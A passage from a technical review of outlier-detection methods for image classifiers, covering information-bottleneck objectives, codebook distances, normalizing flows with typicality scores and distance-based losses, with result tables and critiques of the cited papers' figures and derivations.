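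The four sets of outliers tested were uniform random noise, MNIST digits, FashionMNIST test images flipped horizontally, and the same images flipped vertically. Flipping leaves some image statistics unchanged, so the flipped images should be harder to detect. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC, both in %. "Confidence" is the largest class probability and "entropy" is the entropy of the class probabilities.

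| Outliers | Deterministic: confidence | Deterministic: entropy, temperature 100 | Bottleneck: entropy | Bottleneck: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 81.7 / 86.8 | 0.6 / 99.2 | 43.8 / 90.8 | 9.6 / 97.6 |
| MNIST | 82.6 / 72.9 | 41.9 / 88.9 | 63.3 / 83.2 | 27.3 / 92.7 |
| Horizontal flip | 88.0 / 65.7 | 77.1 / 67.8 | 81.1 / 65.7 | 73.0 / 68.7 |
| Vertical flip | 70.8 / 85.1 | 38.5 / 92.1 | 45.0 / 86.4 | 34.4 / 89.7 |

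The rate beat the deterministic network's confidence on all four sets, by almost 20 points of AUROC on MNIST. Much of this gap comes from a weak baseline. Dividing the deterministic network's logits by a temperature of 100 before the softmax, with no retraining, brought its AUROC on MNIST to within four points of the rate's. With this change, the deterministic network scored higher than the rate on noise and vertical flips.

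Temperature has this effect because it changes what the score measures. When logits are small relative to the temperature T, the K class probabilities are nearly equal and their entropy is approximately ln K − V/(2T²), where V is the variance of the logits across classes. The score then ranks images by V, which can differ greatly between two images that both have a confidence near 1.

In the MNIST results, about half the gain came from changing the network and half from changing the score. At ordinary temperature, the entropy score had an AUROC of 73.2% in the deterministic network and 83.2% in the bottleneck network. Replacing entropy with the rate raised it to 92.7%. But the networks differed in noise, feature dimension and decoder as well as in the rate term, so the gain from changing the network isn't necessarily due to compression. On the flipped images, changing the network made almost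 no difference to the entropy score.

The rate and the entropy also identify different images. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon show a handbag with an unusually long handle that the network classified with great confidence but at a high rate. Other images had a low rate but an uncertain class, often with the prediction split evenly between two kinds of clothing. The entropy was better for finding the network's classification errors, with an AUROC of 91.2% against 84.7% for the rate.

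A high rate does not always indicate a different distribution. One experiment used a version with a two-dimensional feature to rank 10,000 ordinary test images and 10,000 vertically flipped ones by rate. Only five of the ten images with the highest rates were flipped. The other five were ordinary test images, including two that each showed two pairs of trousers. Horizontal flipping hardly changed the rates for most classes, since a mirrored shirt still looks like an ordinary shirt. It clearly raised the rates of sandals, trainers and boots, because the shoes in FashionMNIST nearly all point the same way.

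### A reference distribution for each class

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed that poor outlier detection, vulnerability to attack and overconfidence have a common cause, which is that networks retain too much information about their training data. His objective minimises

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y).

By the decomposition in the first section, this equals the ordinary bottleneck objective with γ = β − 1, but the two objectives lead to different bounds in training.

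The ordinary bound compares every encoded image with one reference distribution r(z). Fischer's bound compares it with a distribution b(z|y) that depends on the label, which he calls the backward encoder. In his FashionMNIST networks, a small network takes the label and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian for that class. The training loss for one image becomes

ln p(z|x) − ln b(z|y) − γ ln q(y|z).

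The first two terms, averaged over features and images, give an upper bound on the within-class information. The bound is exact when b matches the real distribution of features in each class.

In the two-cluster example from the previous section, moving the classes apart raised the average rate although the feature held no more information. With one matching Gaussian for each class, however, Fischer's penalty is zero at any distance, so it neither pulls the classes together nor pushes them apart. Only the cross-entropy pushes them apart, and its effect fades once the decoder can distinguish them.

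A detector cannot compute the divergence from b(z|y) at test time because the label is unknown. Fischer instead used the rate, for which he fitted a mixture of 240 Gaussians to the features. He used a separate optimiser so that fitting the mixture did not influence the encoder.

He trained 60 networks on FashionMNIST, four for each of 15 settings, all with a four-dimensional feature. One setting was deterministic, and the others were ordinary and conditional bottlenecks, each at seven values of β from about 1.4 to 149. All the networks shared the same architecture and training settings, so this comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than the 2018 comparison did. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in % for the settings he tested on outliers. The deterministic network is scored by its entropy, without temperature scaling, and the others by the rate.

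| Outliers | Deterministic | Ordinary, β ≈ 56 | Ordinary, β = 2 | Conditional, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 35.8 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 80.6 / 57.1 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 / 88.4 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 12.3 / 66.7 | 0.1 / 94.4 |
| Vertical flip | 66.8 / 88.6 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 17.3 / 52.7 | 0.0 / 90.7 |
| Adversarial images | 15.4 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 98.7 | 0.0 / 99.7 |

Several of these FPR95 and AUROC values are inconsistent with each other. An FPR95 of 12.3% means that 87.7% of the outliers score above a threshold that 95% of the ID inputs stay below. Each of those outliers therefore scores higher than each of those ID inputs, so the AUROC must be at least 0.877 × 0.95, or 83.3%, but the table has 66.7%. For the conditional bottleneck on vertical flips, an FPR95 of 0.0% requires an AUROC of at least about 95%, but the table has 90.7%. Averaging over several networks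 would not explain this, because the averages must satisfy the same inequality.

The perfect results also warrant some caution. An AUROC of 100.0% on vertical flips means almost every flipped garment had a higher rate than almost every upright one. A similar architecture and score reached 89.7% in 2018.

The best detector was the ordinary bottleneck at β ≈ 56, which compressed less than the other ordinary version tested, at β = 2. Taken at face value, the results do not support the idea that keeping more information harms detection. Fischer concludes that keeping more than the class information may be harmless for detection, whereas keeping less is harmful. He takes the noticeably lower classification accuracy at β = 2 as a sign that this version had lost class information.

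The two networks at β = 2 had almost the same estimated information about the input, close to the label's 2.3 nats, but their AUROCs on uniform noise were 57.1% and 100.0%. So the amount of compression alone does not determine how well the rate detects outliers. The training bound also matters because it affects how accurately the network preserves the class and where it places the features.

### Lost class information as an explanation

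Pan, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, make a similar argument about lost class information. Their method has no compression term. It trains a second feature S alongside Z and minimises

−I(Z;Y) − I(X;S,Y) + I(S;Z).

The first term requires Z to predict the label. The second requires that the image can be reconstructed from S and the label. The third penalises any overlap between S and Z. Details such as a digit's stroke thickness should then end up in S, leaving only the class in Z.

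They trained on MNIST and tuned each competing bottleneck so that its feature held about as much information about the image as the label contains, 2.30 nats. At this level, the ordinary variational bottleneck kept 1.99 nats of class information on test images, and their method kept 2.17. With photographs of indoor scenes as outliers, the ordinary bottleneck had an FPR95 of 27.4% and an AUROC of 94.6%, while their method reached 0.0% and 99.4%. They scored inputs with ODIN, a post-hoc method that combines a high softmax temperature with small changes to the input, rather than with the rate. The result therefore concerns the classifier's output, not coding cost.

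Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the class information that the other methods lose, but their figures do not fit this explanation well. A variant of the bottleneck with a squared compression term and a different estimator kept as much class information on test images as the ordinary version (1.99 nats), but its AUROC was nine points lower, at 85.6%. Something other than the amount of class information must account for that gap.

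They also state a theorem that stronger compression always reduces the class information at the optimum. The theorem cannot hold when each image has one definite label, as the four-input example in the first section showed. The losses that Pan and colleagues measured must therefore come from the bounds, the noise or the optimisation. The detection test was also easy, since photographs of rooms look nothing like handwritten digits.

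### A codebook instead of one reference

*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reference distribution with a codebook of k Gaussians that summarise how the encoder represents the training set. Its method, the Distance Aware Bottleneck, measures an input's uncertainty as its distance from the codebook.

With a codebook, the program compares the entire encoded distribution p(z|x) with each code q_j, whereas with a mixture of k Gaussians it draws a feature and computes how probable that point is under the whole mixture. The codebook comparison needs no sampling because the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula.

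Each input has a probability of belonging to each code,

π_x(j) ∝ π(j) exp( −α D(p(z|x) ‖ q_j) ),

where π(j) is the overall share of code j and α controls how strongly the nearest code dominates. The outlier score is the average distance under these probabilities:

S(x) = Σ_j π_x(j) D(p(z|x) ‖ q_j).

In the earlier two-class example, with one code for each class and equal shares, an ID image of class A scores almost exactly zero. The outlier with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is 8.81 nats from both codes, so it scores 8.81. An outlier encoded like class A still scores almost exactly zero.

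Training adds two penalties to the cross-entropy, both divided by β. One is the mutual information between training inputs and codes, and the other is α times the average distance. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Holding the codebook fixed, update the encoder and decoder by gradient descent on the full loss.
2. Recompute each training image's probabilities π_x(j) from its current distances.
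3. Move the codes towards the images assigned to them. The means follow the gradient, and the covariances have an exact solution.
4. Set each share π(j) to the average of π_x(j) over the training images.

The method reduces to the variational bottleneck when it uses a single code and the KL divergence. If it used one code for every training image, each code could match its image exactly and there would be no compression.

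The main experiment used CIFAR-10 as ID data, a large convolutional network, an eight-dimensional feature and ten codes. The method used no outliers for training or tuning. The table gives the average AUROC in % over ten training runs. DDU, which has no bottleneck, fits Gaussians to a network's features after training.

| Detector | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 95.6 | 89.2 |
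| Ensemble of five classifiers | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| DDU | 98.1 | 89.4 |
| Variational bottleneck, one Gaussian | 90.6 | 74.6 |
| Variational bottleneck, mixture of ten | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| Codebook of ten | 98.6 | 92.2 |

The codebook was best on both sets. More surprisingly, both variational bottlenecks did far worse than the plain classifier, the reverse of the 2018 finding. The images are harder because CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs and many CIFAR-100 classes resemble those in CIFAR-10.

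The mixture also did worse than the single Gaussian, although it was clearly the better reference in the two-class example, which assumed one component for each class. Apostolopoulou and colleagues found that the trained mixture's components instead combined images of different classes, which they blame on plain gradient descent. The mixture's AUROC on house numbers had a standard error or deviation of 8.1 points over the ten runs, which also suggests unstable training. Apostolopoulou and colleagues implemented these methods for comparison with their own, and better tuning might improve them. Still, the result shows that training with the objective does not guarantee a good rate-based detector.

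### Where the codebook's gain comes from

Changing the number of codes changes the shape of the reference, which strongly affected detection. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 74.6% with one code, 91.2% with five and 92.2% with ten. Using more than ten codes brought no further improvement and left some codes with very few images. The codebook does not need a separate code for every class. With five codes, cats and dogs shared one, as did cars and trucks, but detection was almost as good as with ten.

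The weight of the penalty also matters, although the AUROC on CIFAR-100 stayed between 91.4% and 92.2% for β from 100 to 2000. At β = 10,000, where the penalty is weakest, it dropped to 70.0%. This drop is better evidence for the bottleneck term than the earlier experiments provide, but it has two possible explanations. A weak penalty may leave unhelpful information in the feature, or it may leave the training images too far from the codes for distance to be a useful score.

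Apostolopoulou and colleagues also tested the same codebook network using its class confidence as the score. This reached 95.9% on house numbers and 88.9% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the plain classifier. The bottleneck training had hardly changed how well the classifier's own output separates outliers, and the gain appeared only when they used distance from the codebook as the score.

Reducing the feature from eight coordinates to two lowered the AUROC to 74.8% on house numbers and 67.8% on CIFAR-100, while ten coordinates were no better than eight overall. A feature that is too small apparently discards properties that would distinguish outliers, or leaves too little room to separate them from the known classes.

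DDU is a partial control for the bottleneck because it also measures how well an input fits Gaussians in feature space, but without compression. It came within half a point of the codebook on house numbers, which are far outliers, but was 2.8 points behind on CIFAR-100, whose images are near outliers. Even the larger difference might not be due to compression, because DDU also uses a different feature and places other constraints on the network.

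The method also works on top of an existing network. For ImageNet, Apostolopoulou and colleagues attached new layers and a codebook of 1,000 entries to a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. With the 2,000 images of ImageNet-O as outliers, the AUROC was 73.2% when the pretrained part was frozen and only slightly higher, 74.3%, when the whole network was fine-tuned. An ensemble of five classifiers had a lower AUROC, 64.2%, but a higher classification accuracy, 78.4% against 74.7% for the frozen version and 76.1% for the fine-tuned one. ImageNet-O is especially difficult for the ensemble because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence. A score based on something other than class probabilities has an advantage on this dataset that it may not have on other outliers.

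## An invertible network that balances likelihood and classification

In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) applied the bottleneck objective to an invertible network. Unlike the variational classifiers, which keep little more than an image's class, this network discards no information. They used the likelihood it assigns to each image both to classify images and to detect outliers.

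### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a model of a probability distribution. It consists of an invertible network g, which turns an image x into a feature z = g(x) with the same number of dimensions, and a simple distribution q(z), usually a standard Gaussian. Together they define a density for images:

q(x) = q(z) · |det J(x)|.

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of g at x. Its determinant measures how much the network expands a small volume around x. Training raises the average log-density of the training images.

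In one dimension, suppose g(x) = ax and the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The determinant is a, so a larger a raises the density through the second factor, but it also pushes the features away from zero, where the Gaussian is densest. The best compromise is a = 10, which gives the features a standard deviation of 1.

For images, g must be easy to invert and its determinant easy to compute. Ardizzone and colleagues use affine coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, u₁ and u₂, copies u₁ unchanged and replaces u₂ with

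v₂ = u₂ · exp(s(u₁)) + t(u₁).

Ordinary neural networks compute s and t. Inverting the layer doesn't require inverting these networks, because u₁ is still available to recompute s and t, and then u₂ = (v₂ − t)/exp(s). The log-determinant of the layer's Jacobian is the sum of the entries of s. A fixed mixing step between layers ensures that every part of the image eventually changes.

### Classification by likelihood

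An ordinary classifier computes the probability of each class given the image. A generative classifier instead models the density of the image given each class and applies Bayes' rule:

q(y|x) = p(y) q(x|y) / Σ_k p(k) q(x|k).

Ardizzone and colleagues replace the flow's single Gaussian with a mixture of unit-variance Gaussians, one per class, each centred at a learned point μ_y. The Jacobian determinant is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule, so if the classes are equally common, the model predicts the class whose centre is nearest to the encoded input.

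Suppose two classes have centres at +2 and −2 on a line. A feature at 0 is equally far from both, so the prediction is uncertain. A feature at 6 favours the first class by odds of e²⁴ to 1, but its density q(z) is about 0.0003 times the density at that class's centre. A softmax classifier outputs only class probabilities, while a generative classifier also provides the density, which can reveal an outlier when it is low.

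### Adding noise to make the bottleneck finite

Because a flow's feature determines the image exactly, I(X;Z) is infinite for continuous inputs, as it is for other deterministic features. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise ε to each pixel value before the image enters the network, so z = g(x + ε). The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.001, smaller than the step between one possible pixel value and the next. Adding noise was already common with flows, because it turns discrete pixel values into continuous ones.

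They then bound the mutual information from above, using the model's own density in place of the unknown true one:

I(X;Z) ≤ E[log q(z|x) − log q(z)].

The second term is easy to compute because q(z) is a known mixture. For the first, they approximate the network as linear over the tiny range of the noise, g(x + ε) ≈ g(x) + J(x)ε. Given x, the feature is then Gaussian with covariance σ²JJᵀ, and the average of log q(z|x) is

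−E[log |det J|] − d log σ − (d/2) log(2πe),

where d is the number of pixel values. The term −d log σ grows without limit as the noise shrinks. For a small colour photograph with d = 3,072 and σ = 0.001, it is about 21,000 nats. But neither it nor the last term depends on the network's weights, so they can be dropped without affecting training. What remains is the first of the two loss terms:

L_X = E[−log q(z) − log |det J|],

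L_Y = E[−log q(y|z)].

Training minimises L_X + βL_Y, where L_X is the flow's negative log-likelihood for the noisy image and L_Y is the usual cross-entropy, with class probabilities from the mixture. Ardizzone and colleagues prove that, with enough data and small enough noise, L_X and its gradient come arbitrarily close to those of the bound on I(X;Z) without its constant term. The bound equals I(X;Z) only if the flow models the noisy images perfectly.

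The true mutual information, however, does not depend on the network. Since g is invertible, z contains exactly as much information about x as x + ε does, and the data and σ determine that amount. One reviewer makes this point in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020). The bound exceeds the true mutual information by the KL divergence from the true distribution of noisy images to the model's, and training can reduce only that divergence. Lowering L_X thus makes the flow a better model of the images without removing information from the feature. The reviewer wonders whether adding the noise to the feature instead would give a more useful bottleneck.

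### The coefficient and its extremes

At β = 0, the network is an ordinary flow trained without labels. As β grows without limit, only the cross-entropy matters, and the network becomes an ordinary classifier with an invertible architecture. At β = 1, the log q(z) terms in L_X and L_Y cancel, leaving −log q(x|y) plus a constant. This is the standard loss for a flow used as a generative classifier.

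Flows trained with the standard loss classify badly. The loss pulls each image towards the centre of its own class but does not push it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to collapse together. The class also makes up a tiny part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the flow trained this way needed 4.81 bits per pixel value, or about 14,800 bits per image, while the label contains at most 3.3 bits. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) had already reported that raising the accuracy of such flows on CIFAR-10 worsened their likelihoods, even at accuracies far below the state of the art.

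A useful β must therefore be much larger than 1. Ardizzone and colleagues divide L_X by d and vary β/d, so β/d = 1 means β = 3,072 for these images. When every image has one definite label, a flexible enough network could in principle nearly optimize both terms at once, so the trade-off they measured seems to come from the limits of the network and its training rather than from the objective.

### Likelihood and typicality as outlier scores

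The obvious outlier score is the negative log-likelihood, −log q(x), but it can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10. It needed 3.46 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for house numbers, which it had never seen. The average house number therefore had a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than the average CIFAR-10 test image. The house numbers had slightly lower densities in feature space, as a detector would require, but their determinants more than offset this. The determinant is not the whole explanation, because the problem persisted when Nalisnick and colleagues made it constant across images. The problem also occurred in two other kinds of generative model.

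In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), they proposed that a detector should also flag inputs whose likelihood is too high. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the centre has e¹⁵³⁶ times the density of a typical sample. Yet almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it, because there is so little volume near the centre. A point at the centre is therefore both the likeliest point and a very unusual one. Their typicality score measures how far the log-likelihood is from its usual value:

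S(x) = | −log q(x) − H |,

where H is the average of −log q over the training images. They designed the test for batches as well as single images. It has a blind spot, which they acknowledge, for outliers whose likelihoods fall in the usual range.

### The sweep on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Ardizzone and colleagues applied the typicality score to single images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they used four sets of outliers:

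- CIFAR-10 images with rotated colours
- CIFAR-10 images with a little uniform noise
- randomly coloured sketches of objects from the CIFAR-10 classes
- ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images

The first three sets show the training classes with a changed appearance, so only the last one tests the detection of new classes. Even that set overlaps with the training classes, since ImageNet also contains cats and dogs.

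The table gives the classification error, the calibration error, and the AUROC for each set, all in %. The calibration error combines three measures of how far confidence departs from accuracy. Bits per pixel value measure the quality of the density model, and lower is better.

| β/d | Class. error | Calib. error | Bits | Colours | Noise | Sketches | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 4.80 | 70.7 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 55.8 |
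| 0.0003 (β = 1) | 61.8 | 12.6 | 4.81 | 70.7 | 91.0 | 83.3 | 55.8 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 1.3 | 5.25 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| ∞ | 8.7 | 4.0 | 17.27 | 57.0 | 50.2 | 90.3 | 54.4 |

Average detection was worst at the value of β that gave the best accuracy. Ardizzone and colleagues summarise the four AUROCs by their geometric mean, which falls from 74.5% at β = 0 to 68.8% at β/d = 1 and 61.3% in the limit of large β. But the best value differed between sets. Noise was easiest to detect at β = 0, rotated colours at β/d = 1, and sketches in the limit of large β, where the training objective no longer includes the likelihood. The shrunken ImageNet photographs were barely distinguishable from CIFAR-10 at any value.

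The bottleneck objective therefore did not improve average detection over a plain flow. The resulting network classified about as well as an ordinary one of the same invertible design (9.2% error) while keeping part of the flow's ability to detect outliers. It also had the lowest calibration error of the models tested. An ordinary ResNet, which does not have to be invertible, had a lower classification error (6.5%) but a higher calibration error (6.2%). One NeurIPS reviewer found the calibration results very convincing but called the detection score marginal.

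Ardizzone and colleagues also give no AUROC for the ResNet or the variational bottleneck they trained. They report only how much the entropy of the class probabilities rose on outliers. On CIFAR-10, it rose by an average of 0.38 for the invertible network at β/d = 1, compared with 0.18 for the ResNet and 0.17 for the variational bottleneck. But on CIFAR-100 the ResNet had the larger rise, 0.60 against 0.50 for the invertible network at β/d = 0.1. Readers cannot tell from these figures whether typicality detects outliers better than a classifier's confidence does.

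The CIFAR-100 results otherwise follow the same pattern. At β/d = 0.1, the classification error was 42.6% and the mean AUROC 68.3%. In the limit of large β, the error fell to 33.8% and the AUROC to 58.3%. The network trained with the standard loss at β = 1 misclassified 97.9% of the images, hardly better than guessing, yet its AUROC of 70.3% was the highest in the comparison.

### The same trade-off on ImageNet

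Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained larger versions on full-size ImageNet photographs and tried more values of the coefficient. Their outliers were ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial snow. They used a slightly modified typicality test whose upper and lower thresholds cut off equal shares of the training images. In the table, overconfidence is the error rate among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, divided by 0.3%, the highest error rate consistent with that confidence.

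| β/d | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence | Bits | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 2.59 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 67.3 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 71.7 | 4.13 | 6.14 | 73.6 |
| 4 | 73.7 | 4.31 | 8.72 | 70.8 |
| 8 | 74.6 | 4.73 | 12.35 | 65.9 |
| 16 | 75.5 | 4.15 | 17.43 | 62.4 |
| 32 | 76.2 | 4.94 | 22.68 | 55.8 |
| ∞ | 76.3 | 5.12 | 47.01 | 44.2 |

The AUROC of 75.6% at β/d = 1 is the average of the 15 individual results. Mackowiak and colleagues report 67.9%, which does not match those results and is probably a mistake. With the recalculated value, detection gets steadily worse as accuracy improves. They recommend β/d = 2, where accuracy is 4.5 points lower than in the limit of large β and 5.7 points lower than with a ResNet-50.

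The averages combine very different results for individual corruptions. At β/d = 2, the AUROC was 98.5% for impulse noise, but 30.9% for snow, 43.2% for frost and 44.1% for changed brightness. The plain flow at β = 0 was also worse than chance on these three, so giving more weight to the likelihood doesn't fix these failures.

### Why flows give outliers high likelihood

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the problem to what coupling layers learn. A layer can raise the likelihood by using a large scale s, as long as its shift t cancels most of u₂ so that the feature stays small. It therefore learns to predict one part of the image from the other. This can also work on images unlike the training data, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph or drawing. A flow trained on pictures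 of clothing accurately predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits, and so gave the digits high likelihoods.

They also argue that the likelihood objective has limited influence on detection. A real flow never reaches the optimum, so it leaves some probability outside the training data. Moving that probability from one kind of unseen image to another does not change the objective. The same is true of the bottleneck objective, as the example of the fifth input showed. Flows trained to separate two particular datasets succeeded, so the networks can make the distinction but do not learn to from ordinary training. Detection improved when Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed a layer inside the networks that compute s and t, or when they trained the flow on high-level features from another network instead of pixels.

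Mackowiak and colleagues' networks show signs of the same preference for local detail. When β/d was 4 or less, each position in the final feature map responded mainly to a region about 64 pixels wide, roughly the narrowest the design allows. At larger values, it responded to a wider area, as in an ordinary classifier. Altered images could also fool the typicality-based detector. The images that Mackowiak and colleagues altered to deceive the detector and the classifier together had lower contrast. Low contrast raises the likelihood a flow assigns to an image, which seems to have offset the drop caused by the other changes and made the images look typical.

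Later explanations focus on simple images. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show that a model can give a region very high density but almost no total probability if the region is thin enough. This explains why models never generate the outliers they give high likelihoods. Their detector combines the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension of the data around the input, and matches or surpasses the best earlier detectors built on the same models. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) proposes that image complexity controls a flow's likelihood, which it uses to explain why some outliers also pass as typical.

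Flows have improved greatly since 2020. TarFlow, from *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), beat the previous best image likelihoods by a large margin. But Kirichenko and colleagues' argument implies that better likelihoods on ID data need not improve detection. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes generative models as weaker outlier detectors than dedicated discriminative ones, for the reason Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018.

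## Compact classes set far apart: a distance loss and its justification

A more direct way to leave empty space for outliers is to train the network to keep the features of each class close together and the classes far apart. In ten dimensions, halving the radius of a class's region divides its volume by 1,024, so an outlier that landed at random would almost certainly miss every class.

However, the network does not map outliers to random points, as the red triangle example showed. Compact classes help detect outliers that the network already maps away from the known classes, but the training that makes a class compact may also pull similar outliers into it.

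### One sphere per class

Support vector data description, an older method for detecting outliers, encloses most of the training data in a small sphere and flags whatever falls outside. A later version trains a neural network to bring all features close to a single centre. With several classes, one sphere also encloses the space between them, where outliers may fall. Lee, Yu and Yu (2020), in *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore give each class its own region. Their method, Deep-MCDD, models class k as a Gaussian with mean μ_k and the same standard deviation σ_k in all d directions of the feature space. The distance of an input from the class is

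D_k(x) = ‖f(x) − μ_k‖² / (2σ_k²) + d ln σ_k,

where f(x) is the feature. This is the negative log-density under the Gaussian, apart from a constant. For an input x of class y, the loss is

D_y(x) − (1/ν) ln [ exp(b_y − D_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(b_k − D_k(x)) ].

The first term pulls the feature towards its own class mean. The second is the cross-entropy of a classifier that picks the nearest class, with a learned bias b_k for each class. The outlier score is the smallest D_k.

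Suppose two classes have σ = 1, equal biases and means 4 units apart on a line. A feature at a class mean scores 0, an outlier midway between the means scores 2, and an outlier 4 units beyond a class mean scores 8. The cross-entropy at a class mean is 0.0003 nats, so minimizing it does little to move the classes further apart.

Lee and colleagues keep σ_k at 1 or above. Without this floor, the network could map a whole class to one point and lower the loss without limit by shrinking σ_k. They derive the first term of the loss from a KL divergence between the training features, treated as points of zero width, and the Gaussian. That divergence is infinite, and their calculation replaces the infinite part with a constant. The rest is the negative log-likelihood, which is a sensible loss even without the derivation.

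They tested the method on four datasets, holding out each class in turn as the outlier. They compared it with scores from an ordinary classifier, based on either its softmax confidence or the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature lies from the nearest class mean after adjusting for the spread in each direction. The table gives the AUROC in %, averaged over the held-out classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Deep-MCDD |
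|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensor readings | 6 | 74.3 | 87.7 | 98.0 |
| Space shuttle data | 7 | 60.6 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| Drive diagnosis | 11 | 42.5 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
| MNIST | 10 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 88.7 |

Deep-MCDD did better on average, but not in every test. On the drive data, the Mahalanobis distance beat it for six of the eleven held-out classes. On MNIST, Deep-MCDD classified 96.6% of the known digits correctly, against 98.0% for the softmax network. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a ResNet, Deep-MCDD raised the AUROC on small ImageNet patches from 91.2% to 94.5% but lowered it on house numbers from 88.6% to 87.0%.

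Deep-MCDD changes the output layer, the loss and the score together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of compactness. A comparison with two older distance classifiers comes closer to doing so. Those methods require each sample to be nearer to its own class centre than to the others, but not to be near it in absolute terms. They classified well but detected outliers much worse than Deep-MCDD. Some compactness seems to help on the gas sensor data, but varying the weight of the distance term, ν, between 0.01 and 10 hardly affected detection there.

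### A distance loss derived from the bottleneck

*Deep Representation Learning with an Information-theoretic Loss* (Ando, 2021) adds distances between samples to this kind of loss and derives the combination from the bottleneck objective. It assumes a few labelled examples from each known class.

Ando interprets the relevance term, I(Z;Y), as closeness to the class centre. Under a Gaussian model of each class, a feature near its class centre has a high probability given its class, so maximising relevance means reducing the squared distance to that centre. The compression term, I(X;Z), is interpreted as distance between samples. The derivation averages log p(z|x) over pairs of an input x and a feature z. With Gaussian noise, log p(z|x) falls as the squared distance between z and the feature of x grows, so minimising the average pushes samples apart.

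The second step has an error. Ando averages over independently drawn x and z, whereas mutual information requires pairs in which z actually comes from x:

I(X;Z) = E_matched[log p(z|x)] − E[log p(z)].

If the noise is fixed, the first term is constant, because the distance between a feature and its noiseless value depends only on the noise. The second term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the features, which grows as they spread out.

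An example with two equally likely inputs shows the consequence. Their noiseless features are d apart, and the Gaussian noise has variance 1. When x and z are drawn independently, they belong to different inputs half the time, so the average squared distance between z and x's noiseless feature is 1 + d²/2. The average of log p(z|x) is therefore −d²/4 plus a constant. The table compares the change in this average with the true mutual information, both in nats.

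| Distance d | Change in Ando's quantity | True I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.34 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.63 |
| 8 | −16 | 0.69 |

The true mutual information is zero when the two features are indistinguishable and rises towards ln 2 = 0.69 nats as the feature comes to identify the input. A training step that lowers Ando's quantity by moving the two points apart therefore raises the mutual information it is meant to reduce. The CLUB bound subtracts the same average, so minimising the bound would pull the points together.

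Distances between samples can provide a valid estimate of compression. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, bound the entropy of a mixture from above and below using the distances between its components. For the two points, their bounds on the mutual information are

−ln[½(1 + e^(−d²/8))] ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ −ln[½(1 + e^(−d²/2))].

At d = 2, the lower bound is 0.22 nats and the upper bound is 0.57 nats, while the true value is 0.34. Both bounds increase with distance and level off at ln 2, so a compression term built from either one would draw samples together.

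In Ando's loss, the term derived from relevance is the one that compresses. For example, with four inputs in two classes that are far apart, moving the two members of each class from 4 units apart to 2 lowers the within-class information from 0.63 to 0.34 nats. Moving two classes apart raises the information about the class. The complete loss can thus behave somewhat like a bottleneck, but with the roles of its two terms exchanged. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* supports this reading, since its experiments on noisy networks traced falling I(X;Z) to the clustering of samples from the same class. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a small amount of noise changes a network's performance and representations little, so such results are relevant to ordinary networks too.

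The error does not prevent the loss from detecting outliers, because pushing classes apart can still make room between them. This geometric argument does not depend on any claim about compression.

### The held-out digit

Ando tested the loss on MNIST by holding out one digit as the outlier class and using 100 labelled samples from the known digits. The outlier score came from a kernel density estimate, which sums small bumps of probability placed around each reference feature. An input where the total density is low counts as an outlier. Ando measured performance over ten runs with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The chance level of AUPRC, unlike that of AUROC, depends on the share of outliers in the test set, so the two measures are not comparable.

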